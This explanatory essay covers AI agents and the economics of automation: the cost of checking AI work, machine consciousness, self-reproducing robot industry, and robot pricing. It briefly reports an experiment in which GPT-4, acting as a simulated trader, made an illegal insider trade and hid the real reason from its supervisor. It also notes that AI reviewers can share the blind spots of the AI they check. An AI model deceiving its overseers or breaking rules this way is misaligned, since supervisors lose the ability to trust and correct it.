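Cheaper methods of checking can leave many errors in place. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. But if an AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, nearly the full 10% could get through. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of review would create false confidence. A firm can also inspect a random sample to estimate how many errors there are, but most of them will remain uncorrected. People who can check the work could also become scarcer, because they often learn to judge it by first doing the simple jobs that firms are now automating.

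These conclusions come from a theoretical model and depend heavily on its assumptions. Catalini and colleagues count the whole time until an error could appear as part of the cost, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome. Their example is an investor who waits years to learn whether a company succeeds. But an investor can back 20 companies at once, so the cost for each one is much less than several years of the investor's time. Clark liked the paper's ideas but suspected that AI had written parts of the economic theory, which seemed to him mostly for show. He could not confirm this, although Catalini and colleagues thank four chatbots for their help with the manuscript.

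Whatever the details of the model, computing power has become cheaper far faster than expert time. Makers can respond by designing work that is easy to check, for example by having a robot photograph each part and measure the force on each bolt. This makes it safer to leave the robot alone, and it suits Drexler's bounded services better than an agent with a vague, long-term goal.

### Capability without consciousness

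As far as anyone knows, a machine can be an agent without being conscious. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A robot that pulls its hand away from a hot surface may only be reacting to a sensor, without feeling pain.

*Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) is a debate between the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. Chalmers called a system autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and he doubted that autonomy required consciousness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had sent in a question about the same distinction, gave the example of AlphaGo, which pursues the goal of winning at the board game Go and is extremely good at it without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness in any interesting sense. He thought what mattered was whether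 a system could examine its own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely.

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks very capable machines might need consciousness even less than people do. In *Will Robots Wake Up?*, she compares them to experienced drivers. A learner has to concentrate on every detail, but someone who has driven the same road for years can drive it with little awareness. An AI that had mastered nearly every task might seldom need anything like the learner's attention.

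People in the debate also use "autonomy" to mean different things. Dennett treated it as a synonym for free will and didn't want AI to have it completely. A factory wants much less autonomy in a robot, which should decide how to grip a part without asking but not choose where it works. Chalmers expected competition in finance, war and science to remove people from decisions anyway. He pointed out that Tesla's cars had once only displayed a route and could now follow it on motorways.

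### Why conscious machines might stay in research

The argument for keeping conscious machines off the market is that firms buy robots to do work, and nobody has shown that consciousness would make them better at it. The owner of a conscious robot may also owe it something, such as relief from suffering or continued existence. Firms want property they can switch off, resell or scrap, so they will choose an unconscious machine if it does the same job. Only researchers would then have a reason to build a conscious one.

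In the 1990s, Dennett took part in a research project of roughly this kind, which built a humanoid robot called Cog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rodney Brooks, who now doubts that humanoids will soon learn dexterity, co-led the project. Cog was the size of an adult, with two arms and camera eyes, but it had no legs and its builders bolted it to a stand. It had 64 processors, each about as powerful as a Macintosh II. The team hoped that it would learn from people during a long artificial infancy. Dennett's 1994 paper *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* explains that the aim was to build a robot that could interact with people and look after itself, not to make it conscious.

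In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, another paper from the same year, Dennett (1994) predicted that conscious robots would probably always cost too much to make. He saw no deeper obstacle, since he regarded people as a sort of robot that evolution had designed. He compared the task to making a gall bladder atom by atom, which is possible in principle but which nobody will ever do.

Dennett also gave a reason to doubt his own prediction. Artificial heart valves are far simpler than natural ones and still work well, so a conscious robot might not need to be nearly as complex as a human body. Even if the first one were enormously expensive, later ones might not be, since he expected the team to copy whatever Cog learned straight into its successor. So high cost could explain why nobody builds a conscious machine, but not why a company that already had one would refuse to sell copies.

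By 2019 Dennett was giving more weight to whether anyone should want such machines. He told Chalmers that conscious AI was possible in the way a bridge across the Atlantic is, and that the world already had plenty of conscious agents. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) argued that people should make "tools, not colleagues". Tools have no rights and can't resent a clumsy user. He doubted that a robot could take responsibility for decisions as a colleague does, because no penalty would make its promises credible. Prison would be little punishment for a machine, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software.

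Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist who pointed out that software can act on the world without a body, took a similar position on ownership. In her 2010 essay, which has the deliberately provocative title *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people should build and treat robots as servants they own rather than companions with claims of their own. She reasoned that people remain responsible for a robot because they choose its goals and design, and that they can choose not to build one to which they would owe anything.

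Firms have commercial reasons to take this advice. Schneider expects that a company selling a conscious robot could be accused of slavery and face demands to ban the work it built the robot to do. Permanently shutting the robot down might count as a crime. Leaving consciousness out is the simplest way to avoid these problems, and she thinks some companies may do so without trying, because they will build only what the job requires. She compares the result to an MP3 file, which omits part of the original sound but is good enough for most listeners.

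But a moral duty to a conscious machine would begin before its sale. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, in Scientific American's *We Shouldn’t Try to Make Conscious Software*, notes that programmers repeatedly start and stop software while debugging it. If each running copy were conscious, they might have to keep them all running. At an assumed computing cost of $2 an hour per copy, 1,000 copies would cost about $17.5 million a year. Schneider likewise expects duties to arise at the prototype stage. A company that used a conscious system only internally would still be making it work. The moral argument is therefore mainly a reason not to build conscious machines at all.

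Concern about machine consciousness supports confinement in one situation, when a developer suspects that a system it has already built is conscious. Ten copies in the laboratory are ten possible victims, and selling a million would multiply the possible harm by 100,000. Holding the system back would also give researchers time to investigate whether it is conscious.

Moral concern for machines can also favour mass production, if the machines are happy. Davies imagines a small computer that is happier than any person and uses no more energy than a light bulb. Some ethical theories imply that humanity should then make as many of these computers as it can, though no current business plan resembles this.

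### Would introspection and imagination pay?

Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist, rejects the claim that consciousness has no commercial value. In *We Need Conscious Robots*, published in Nautilus, he argues that consciousness would not have evolved in people unless it had useful functions, and that machines could use those functions too. He runs Araya, a Tokyo company that aims to create conscious AI, so he has a professional interest in this argument.

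One of these functions is introspection, the ability to report on one's own mental states. Kanai's team was training neural networks to describe to one another how they had performed a task. The networks developed their own language for this because the training rewarded them when another machine could follow their instructions. Kanai hopes people will eventually be able to ask an AI system why it made a decision.

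The other function is imagination, or what Kanai calls counterfactual information generation. He cites people with brain damage who can't name an object they see but can still reach for it correctly, unless an experimenter makes them wait first. He concludes that consciousness helps keep information available after it has left the senses, which an agent needs for planning. His team also gave simulated truck drivers a form of curiosity, and the drivers worked out how to climb a hill without being given that goal.

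Both abilities could lower the cost of supervising a robot. Suppose a robot moves 60 containers an hour and gets six wrong. An employee who checks every container, at ten seconds each, needs ten minutes. If the robot can tell when it is unsure and flags ten containers that include all six mistakes, the employee needs less than two minutes. A robot that can imagine the result of a movement could also avoid some of the mistakes.

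None of this shows that the robot has to be conscious. Kanai himself observes that a pocket calculator can estimate confidence if someone programs it with statistical formulas. He says conscious AI is inevitable if introspection and imagination are among the main ingredients of consciousness, but scientists don't agree that they are. Davies thinks it is far from clear that consciousness would help with any task people want computers to do. A firm would pay for better self-monitoring whether or not conscious experience came with it.

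A firm also cannot assume that a machine's account of itself is true. Catalini and colleagues describe an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 acted as a trader in a simulated company. It made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid the real reason from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Such reports would reduce the cost of checking a machine only if people could verify them independently.

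Some customers might pay for consciousness. Schneider suggests that people will want companions that really feel something, and Dennett expected care of the elderly to become the main market for AI. But a buyer can't tell a conscious companion from a good imitation. The maker of the imitation could charge the same price without the obligations that come with a conscious companion, and so would have the advantage unless someone invented a reliable test.

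### Consciousness that nobody planned or noticed

Firms can deliberately choose unconscious machines only if they can tell which machines are conscious. Davies reports that only 58% of consciousness researchers in a survey considered the most popular theory promising. The three most popular theories differ on whether, or under what conditions, a computer could be conscious. Any test for consciousness depends on a theory, so a company that applied several tests could get conflicting results for the same robot.

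Experts also disagree about whether consciousness could arise without anyone intending it. Kanai and Schneider both think it would probably take deliberate engineering. Chalmers is less sure. According to Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025), he told a symposium in Dennett's memory that current language models were most likely not conscious, but that there was a "significant chance" of conscious ones within five or ten years. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz was inclined to say that current models were not conscious in any meaningful way, because they have no self-sustaining internal activity. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that nobody knows what it takes for a system to be conscious.

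If Chalmers is right, the first conscious machines could be ordinary commercial products. Their makers would have developed them to answer questions or control robots, and might have sold millions before anyone had good evidence that they were conscious. The economic argument would then fail, because firms can't avoid making conscious machines if they don't know they are making them.

A company can evidently take seriously the possibility that it has obligations to its AI and still sell that AI, at least while the question is uncertain. According to Tufts Now, several speakers were worried by Anthropic's concern for its Claude models, and Anthropic sells access to many of those models. A company might act differently if a court or a widely accepted test established a definite duty.

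Dennett expected the opposite mistake to be more common. In his debate with Chalmers, he recalled that students at MIT met to discuss their moral obligations to the robot Cog, though it was nowhere near conscious. A teaching assistant once shook Cog's hand while the arm was clamped to a bench, unattached to the body, and it moved so smoothly that she screamed that it was alive. Chalmers added that people are most inclined to call a system conscious if it has eyes. Makers of humanoid robots could therefore face demands for robot rights long before there is any reason to grant them, though makers of mechanical arms and forklifts probably would not.

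## Machines that make more machines

Robots that rarely need help add to the supply of labour and, unlike human workers, can be manufactured. This difference hardly matters while robots are few and clumsy, but it would change how fast an economy can grow if machines could do all the work.

At present, a country that keeps adding machines runs short of people to use them. Suppose doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but doubling machines alone raises it by only 26%. After five such doublings of machines alone, the country has 32 times as many machines but only about three times the output. Each new machine adds less output than the one before, but all of them wear out, so eventually all the country's investment goes to replacing old machines. After that, it can grow only through better technology or a larger population.

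If machines can also do the workers' jobs, the country can double its machines and its labour together, and 32 times as many machines produce 32 times as much. Such capital is self-reproducing, meaning that the machines, factories and energy supply can together make more of themselves without human labour. No single robot has to copy itself, because one factory could make motors and another steel, while a third assembled the robots that worked in all three.

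Nobody has such machines yet. An estimate of how fast they would multiply if somebody had them doesn't show how likely it is that anybody will.

### The growth formula

Growth rate = s × A

Doubling time = ln 2 / (s × A)

A is the yearly output of a unit of machine capital, minus what is needed to replace worn-out machines. For example, if machines worth $100 produce $80 of goods a year after covering their own replacement, A is 0.8. The owners reinvest a share s of that output. The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.69.

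| Share reinvested (A = 0.8) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 10 months |
| Half | 0.40 | 21 months |
| One fifth | 0.16 | 52 months |

Growth compounds continuously, so at a rate of 0.8 the stock is 2.2 times as large after a year. The formula doesn't include workers, and growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate. In practice, better technology would raise A and scarcer materials would lower it.

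Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. So even the bottom row of the table assumes more new investment than today's economy makes. People have little reason to invest more while there is nobody to run the extra factories.

### Hanson's model of 2001

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2001. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, describes how he added intelligent machines to a standard model of economic growth. With cautious assumptions, output in his model grew by 4.3% a year before the machines were in wide use and by about 40% a year afterwards. At the later rate, output doubles in about two years instead of 16.

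Hanson's faster rate is roughly the rate at which computers were improving, so his result depends on continued technical progress. Later economists found that such progress may not be essential. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this research, concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not be enough.

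### Binder's calculation

Binder's essay mostly gives results. The method is in his technical series of online posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and has four steps.

1. He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The essay mentions 402 industries. The calculation uses the 398 for which the tables list both a product and an industry that makes it.
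2. He adds the buildings and equipment that each industry needs, including public roads and water systems, and the rate at which they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4%.
3. He replaces the workers. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its whole wage bill, and robots in proportion to the part that pays for physical work. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 server replaces about 130.
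4. He calculates the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

The fourth step comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, the economy must produce at least a fixed multiple of the amount of each good that it uses as an input. The largest multiple that works for every good at once gives the maximum growth rate. In Binder's version, this equation has to hold for each good:

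Output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Making $1 of steel a year uses up 20 cents of steel and needs $1 of machines. Making $1 of machines a year uses up 40 cents of steel and needs 50 cents of machines. A fifth of all machines wear out each year. With $100 million of machines, the economy can make $50 million of steel and $100 million of new machines a year. Steelmaking uses $10 million of the steel, and machine-making uses the other $40 million. Of the new machines, $20 million replace old ones and $80 million add to the stock, so the growth rate is 80% a year.

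The growth rate depends heavily on the mix of industries. If the same machines made $70 million of steel and $60 million of machines, they would add only $40 million to the stock and leave $32 million of surplus steel. The growth rate would start at 0.4.

Vienneau (2014) pointed out in *Even if workers could live on air* that growth would be finite even if wages were zero and robots made robots. Machines would still need steel and electricity, and producing those takes more machines.

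### Results and assumptions

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
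| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could run factories day and night, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The table supports the essay's main claims that output would double in roughly a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

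The essay also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This is close to the 21 months the simple formula gives with A = 0.8, so the essay's figure probably leaves out the delays. With delays, costlier resources and similar consumption, the table gives 26 months for plants staffed around the clock and three years for plants run as they are now.

Binder assumes that machines can do all the work and that technology otherwise stays the same. In the essay, he says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In his technical series, however, the same increase cuts the growth rate by about 40% if plants are run as they are now, raising the doubling time from 15 months to 25.

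Costs that high are plausible. Agility's Digit robot sells for about $200,000, and if it worked at half human speed, a firm would have to invest about 13 times as much in robots as Binder assumes to get the same work done. He would answer that mass production and better AI will improve both price and speed. The cost of computing is even less certain, because he relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

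In his central case, robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up almost 20% and machinery 17%, compared with about 5% and 1% in the United States today. The pace depends mostly on how quickly the economy can build and equip factories.

Input-output tables have worked well for a more modest task. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting an economy much like the one in his tables, whereas Binder applies the 2017 tables to an economy in which machinery's share of output is 16 times larger. Binder also calculated growth rates for 18 mostly rich countries and found them similar to the American rate, although he excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom from the median because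 of problems with their data. He couldn't find reliable data for China, where most humanoids are made.

Growth may also be faster than this estimate. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets firms choose production methods that suit cheap robot labour, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Some of these methods are old. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, so it would be the better investment if robot labour were cheap.

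Some economists who expect full automation expect slower growth than this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario from Korinek and Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year, which would double output about every four years. The simple formula gives almost the same growth, about 17% a year, if A is 0.8 and owners reinvest a fifth of output, so part of the disagreement may be about how much people would reinvest. Binder also measures physical output, whereas growth statistics use prices, which would fall for goods that machines make in enormous quantities.

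### Starting from today's economy

The United States would need several years to reach these growth rates, because it produces too many services and consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition with a less detailed version of the tables. He keeps consumption at its present level and puts the rest of output into growth.

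Machinery and metal output double within months, since both industries start small. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors. With plants run as they are now, energy output doubles after 4.3 years, again 1.9 years later, and again a year and a half after that. Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years. If building anything new takes half a year and investors reinvest half of total output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running around the clock.

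The transition does not need much money at first. Binder also considers a simpler case in which investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of national income, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about 12 years. Investing 130 times less delays this by only about seven years because the automated sector can make up the difference by doubling in size seven times.

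In the sector-by-sector model, a single planner directs investment across the whole economy. Real firms would compete for the same machine tools without knowing one another's plans, and some would build the wrong factories. The model also starts with a mature technology, although Binder accepts there may be a slower period before investors respond.

He compares his robot numbers with Epoch AI's estimate that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Makers will probably ship 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026. To reach even 5 million in 2030, they would have to double production more than six times in four years, or about every seven months.

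### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder begins his calculation at full automation. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins earlier, when AI can do people's mental work but there are few good robots. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the article. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

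In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI tells them what to do while it reorganises the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect individual workers to become twice as productive and better management to make firms three times as productive, while the number of manual workers doubles as people lose office jobs. These gains multiply to 12, which they round down. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the increase could happen within a few years.

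The tenfold estimate looks high. Workers at well-run firms are more productive partly because the firms are well run, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the improvement twice. Doubling the number of workers without adding machines would also raise output by only about 59% in the example at the start. In the data Binder uses, a factory at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the spread between good and bad factories to causes that AI could remove.

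Workers might also refuse to take instructions from AI. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would put up with it.

The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Robots gradually take over the physical work, including making robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things from atoms. Davidson and Hadshar include it because small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

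Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the stock of robots would double at first. One compares what factories produce with what they own. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so at that rate they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Reinvesting continuously would shorten this to about 17 months, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this capital two to four times as productive. They also expect the gain from running factories at night to outweigh the cost of replacing human workers, and conclude that the number of robots would double in roughly a year or less.

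The other method, similar to Binder's payback calculation, is to calculate how long a robot would take to earn back its construction cost. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, at twice the average worker's speed, would do $240,000 of work a year and cover its $100,000 cost in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an estimate of six months, using similar reasoning.

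But earning $100,000 produces a robot only if a factory has room to build one. Davidson and Hadshar point out that today's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for years. If the owner normally spreads that cost over ten years but has to double the number of robots in one year, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

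The two methods agree partly because both use rough two- or threefold adjustments that could easily have been different. Davidson and Hadshar give the answer as "on the order of a year" in one place and "a few years" in another. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

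Unlike Binder in his main estimate, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 20%, and the first doubling takes a year, then nine doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. There would then be 512 times as many robots. Growth can't accelerate forever, so they look to biology for a limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, which shows that fast reproduction is physically possible but is weak evidence that engineers could build a factory that does the same.

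### What the tables leave out about chips

An input-output table lists the silicon and machinery that a chip factory buys, but not what its engineers know. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is not in any manual.

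Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may also become good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. She notes that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of them. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but he isn't sure that a labour shortage is preventing companies from building them. He says that most routine work in these factories is probably automated already, and that the remaining workers deal with unusual problems.

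Their interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, and automating a small supplier may not be worth the trouble. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work, but Brooks thinks such robots are more than a decade away.

In AgiBot's trial at a tablet factory, the first workstation took far longer to set up than later copies, which gives some support to both Lee and Cotra. Once machines have learned a job, that knowledge can be copied quickly, but a self-reproducing economy would need them to learn an enormous number of different jobs. If people are still there to teach the machines, the need for tacit knowledge seems more likely to delay full automation than to prevent it.

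A similar argument took place in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One reader thought advanced chip production might be the main obstacle, perhaps to the fourth doubling if not the first, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder, posting as djbinder, answered that chip-making needs only a small share of all physical capital, so the economy could expand it early. He conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. His calculation also assumes that somebody has already done the research needed to create the AI and the robots.

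### Tasks that resist automation

Binder thinks production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, while people still do one task in 20. If they had to do only one task in 100, production could grow 100-fold, or between six and seven doublings. He expects that AI would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

Lee doubts that people could move to wherever the remaining work is. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine there has a problem it can't solve, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings. The person at the mine may be idle most of the day but can't help at another mine. Cotra thinks it plausible that a few thousand people could support millions of robots. Lee puts the number far higher, possibly in the tens of millions. That is still less than 1% of the world's population, so the need for workers would limit growth mainly if the number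 of places that needed a person grew with production.

The economists Jones and Tonetti model growth by treating every task as essential, so that even unlimited production of some things leaves total output finite. The tasks that machines do badly are "weak links". Using historical US automation rates, they find that AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, although growth eventually explodes. They describe the work as very preliminary.

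*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) projects much faster change. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of other research makes growth explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. The two results are compatible because Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at roughly its historical pace, while Davidson and colleagues assume that AI speeds it up. Neither paper establishes which assumption is right.

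### Construction, permits and energy

Capital tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing, and the loss is larger in an economy that could otherwise double in ten months. Binder illustrates this with a one-industry model, in which every new machine starts work only after a delay:

Growth rate = A × e^(−growth rate × delay)

| Delay (A = 0.8, everything reinvested) | Doubling time |
|---|---|
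| None | 10 months |
| 6 months | 14 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 4 years | 31 months |

Construction delays slow growth considerably but don't stop it. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones sit idle for almost no time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one or two years. Binder assumes that robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months.

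Permit delays are different because a company can apply before it spends much on materials, so waiting ties up little capital. But if permits took four years and the economy doubled every year, companies would have to apply for 16 times as much capacity as they currently had. Few planning offices could process that many applications, and neighbours would object to many of them.

In his faster scenarios, Binder removes regulatory delays entirely. He accepts that regulation will slow the robots down, but argues that it can't stop them because some state or country would always allow them and become much richer. Forethought, summarizing an interview with him, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. A few permissive places could start the process, but they would still need to import minerals and chips from countries that might refuse to sell.

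Energy is probably the most serious physical constraint. Creating enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore calculates growth with other energy sources, assuming the costs expected in 2030 and plants staffed around the clock. Output would double in about 17 months with nuclear power or 18 with solar panels and batteries, compared with 11 for fossil fuels at today's costs.

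The solar figure assumes batteries that store four hours of electricity. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. The true doubling time with solar power would be longer unless factories could stop when there was no sun, but stopping would reduce the output of their machines.

Metals are less of a problem, at least for the first few doublings. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Copper is the most worrying metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require about as much again. Binder estimates that if the economy were ten times its present size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting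 it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, but it makes motors and transformers about 30% larger and heavier.

### How likely is full automation?

A person who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Binder mostly agrees about the limits of his calculation. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He says they may be right, but that their prediction is about technology rather than economics.

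Cotra and Lee have both forecast a demanding version of this condition, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI: machines that could run the mines, power stations and chip factories and keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, perhaps through a new technology other than robots. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

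Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that the cost of repairs and human help left too little profit.

Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. This is compatible with very fast growth. Makers that started at 50,000 robots a year and doubled production annually would need 11 years to reach 100 million a year. Lee's main disagreement with Cotra is about when anyone will have a robot worth making in such numbers.

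Both would watch how many humanoids companies make and how capable they become, and Lee would especially watch cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids, even ones with poor hands, would suggest he was wrong. Humanoids became cheaper and more numerous in 2026, but their makers have published too little about breakdowns to show whether they are reliable.

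## Competition, demand and who keeps the profit

A technology can make an economy much richer while earning its maker very little. If many firms can build capable robots, they will undercut one another, and most of the benefit will go to the people who buy the robots' work. A firm considering mass production therefore has to ask how long it could charge more than its costs.

### The price of an hour of robot work

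Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts five years and works 6,000 hours a year. At 5% interest, the machine costs $7,500 a year, or $1.25 an hour. Energy, computing and upkeep might bring the total to $3 an hour. Suppose also that the robot is as productive as a person and needs no supervisor, which would make it much better than any robot a factory could buy in 2026.

The first owners can charge $28 an hour rather than $3 and still find plenty of business, because their customers would otherwise pay a worker $30. Once many firms own such robots, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, and the price falls towards $3. The table's figures for how many robots customers would want at each price are assumptions.

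| Price per robot hour | Owner's profit per robot per year | Saving against a $30 worker, per robot per year | Robots wanted | Total profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28 | $150,000 | $12,000 | 100,000 | $15 billion |
| $15 | $72,000 | $90,000 | 1 million | $72 billion |
| $5 | $12,000 | $150,000 | 5 million | $60 billion |
| $3 | $0 | $162,000 | 8 million | $0 |

The owner's profit and the customer's saving add up to $162,000 in every row, so competition only changes who gets the money. If the replaced workers find no other job, much of the customer's saving is the wages those workers used to earn.

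A single firm that controlled all the robots would charge $15, the price that maximizes total profit, and build a million of them. In this example, a monopoly would still mass-produce robots, but competing firms would build eight times as many.

Early profits last as long as robots are scarce. An occupation with a million full-time workers supplies about 2 billion hours of work a year, and replacing all of those hours would take about 333,000 robots. Until firms own that many, customers still have to hire some people, so an hour of robot work sells for about as much as an hour of human work. Makers would need about six years to build that many robots at the 2026 rate of humanoid shipments, or about three if they doubled production every year.

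The economists Korinek and Suh describe a similar sequence for computing power in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). At first, the new machines earn as much as the workers they compete with, and both earn less as firms add machines. Once machines do all the work, their earnings drop sharply until they are no more profitable than other equipment. Korinek and Suh say this adjustment could take a long time.

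### How much the maker can charge

A robot maker can take a share of the early profits by charging more for its robots. If robot work sells for $28 an hour, a robot earns $157,500 a year after running costs. A buyer who expected to earn that much for five years would pay up to $630,000 for the robot. If the buyer expected the price of robot work to drop to $3 an hour after one year, they would still pay about $170,000. The maker can charge these prices only until a competitor offers a similar robot for less.

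China already has many competing robot makers, and some prices are falling. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports a cut in the R1's starting price from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, although Gasgoo gives 29,900 as the price in 2025. In Global Times' *Falling prices, broad use scenarios fuel Chinese adoption of humanoid robots* (2026), a robot enthusiast recalls that robot dogs cost 60,000 to 80,000 yuan a few years ago. Some basic models now cost just over 10,000.

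Rapid growth has not made most of these companies profitable. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) reports that UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids rose more than 15-fold in the first half of 2026, yet its net loss widened by 23% to 339 million yuan. Dobot's loss grew by 164%. Unitree made a profit of 274 million yuan, 19% less than a year earlier. Its research spending rose by about 82 million yuan, more than the fall in profit, so price competition may not have directly caused the decline. But a company in a crowded market may have to spend that much to keep up.

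Unitree also shows that a maker can keep high margins for a while. Its gross margin across all products rose from 44% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Global Times' *What’s behind robotics firm’s stock halving from its debut peak* (2026), even though its margin on humanoids fell. But research and education customers brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial customers only 9%. A university doesn't compare a robot's price with a warehouse worker's wage, so these margins are weak evidence of what Unitree could earn by selling robot labour.

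Investors have had trouble valuing that future business. Unitree's shares reached 1,100 yuan on their first day of trading in August 2026 and later fell to about 514. Even then, the company was worth 355 times its yearly profit, compared with about 19 times for the battery maker CATL.

### What could protect the profit

Any number of firms can use the knowledge of how to build a robot at once. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that an innovator can still profit by keeping the knowledge secret or patenting it. But if many equally able firms can try to innovate, competition removes the expected profit. A few innovators may become extremely rich while most earn little for their efforts.

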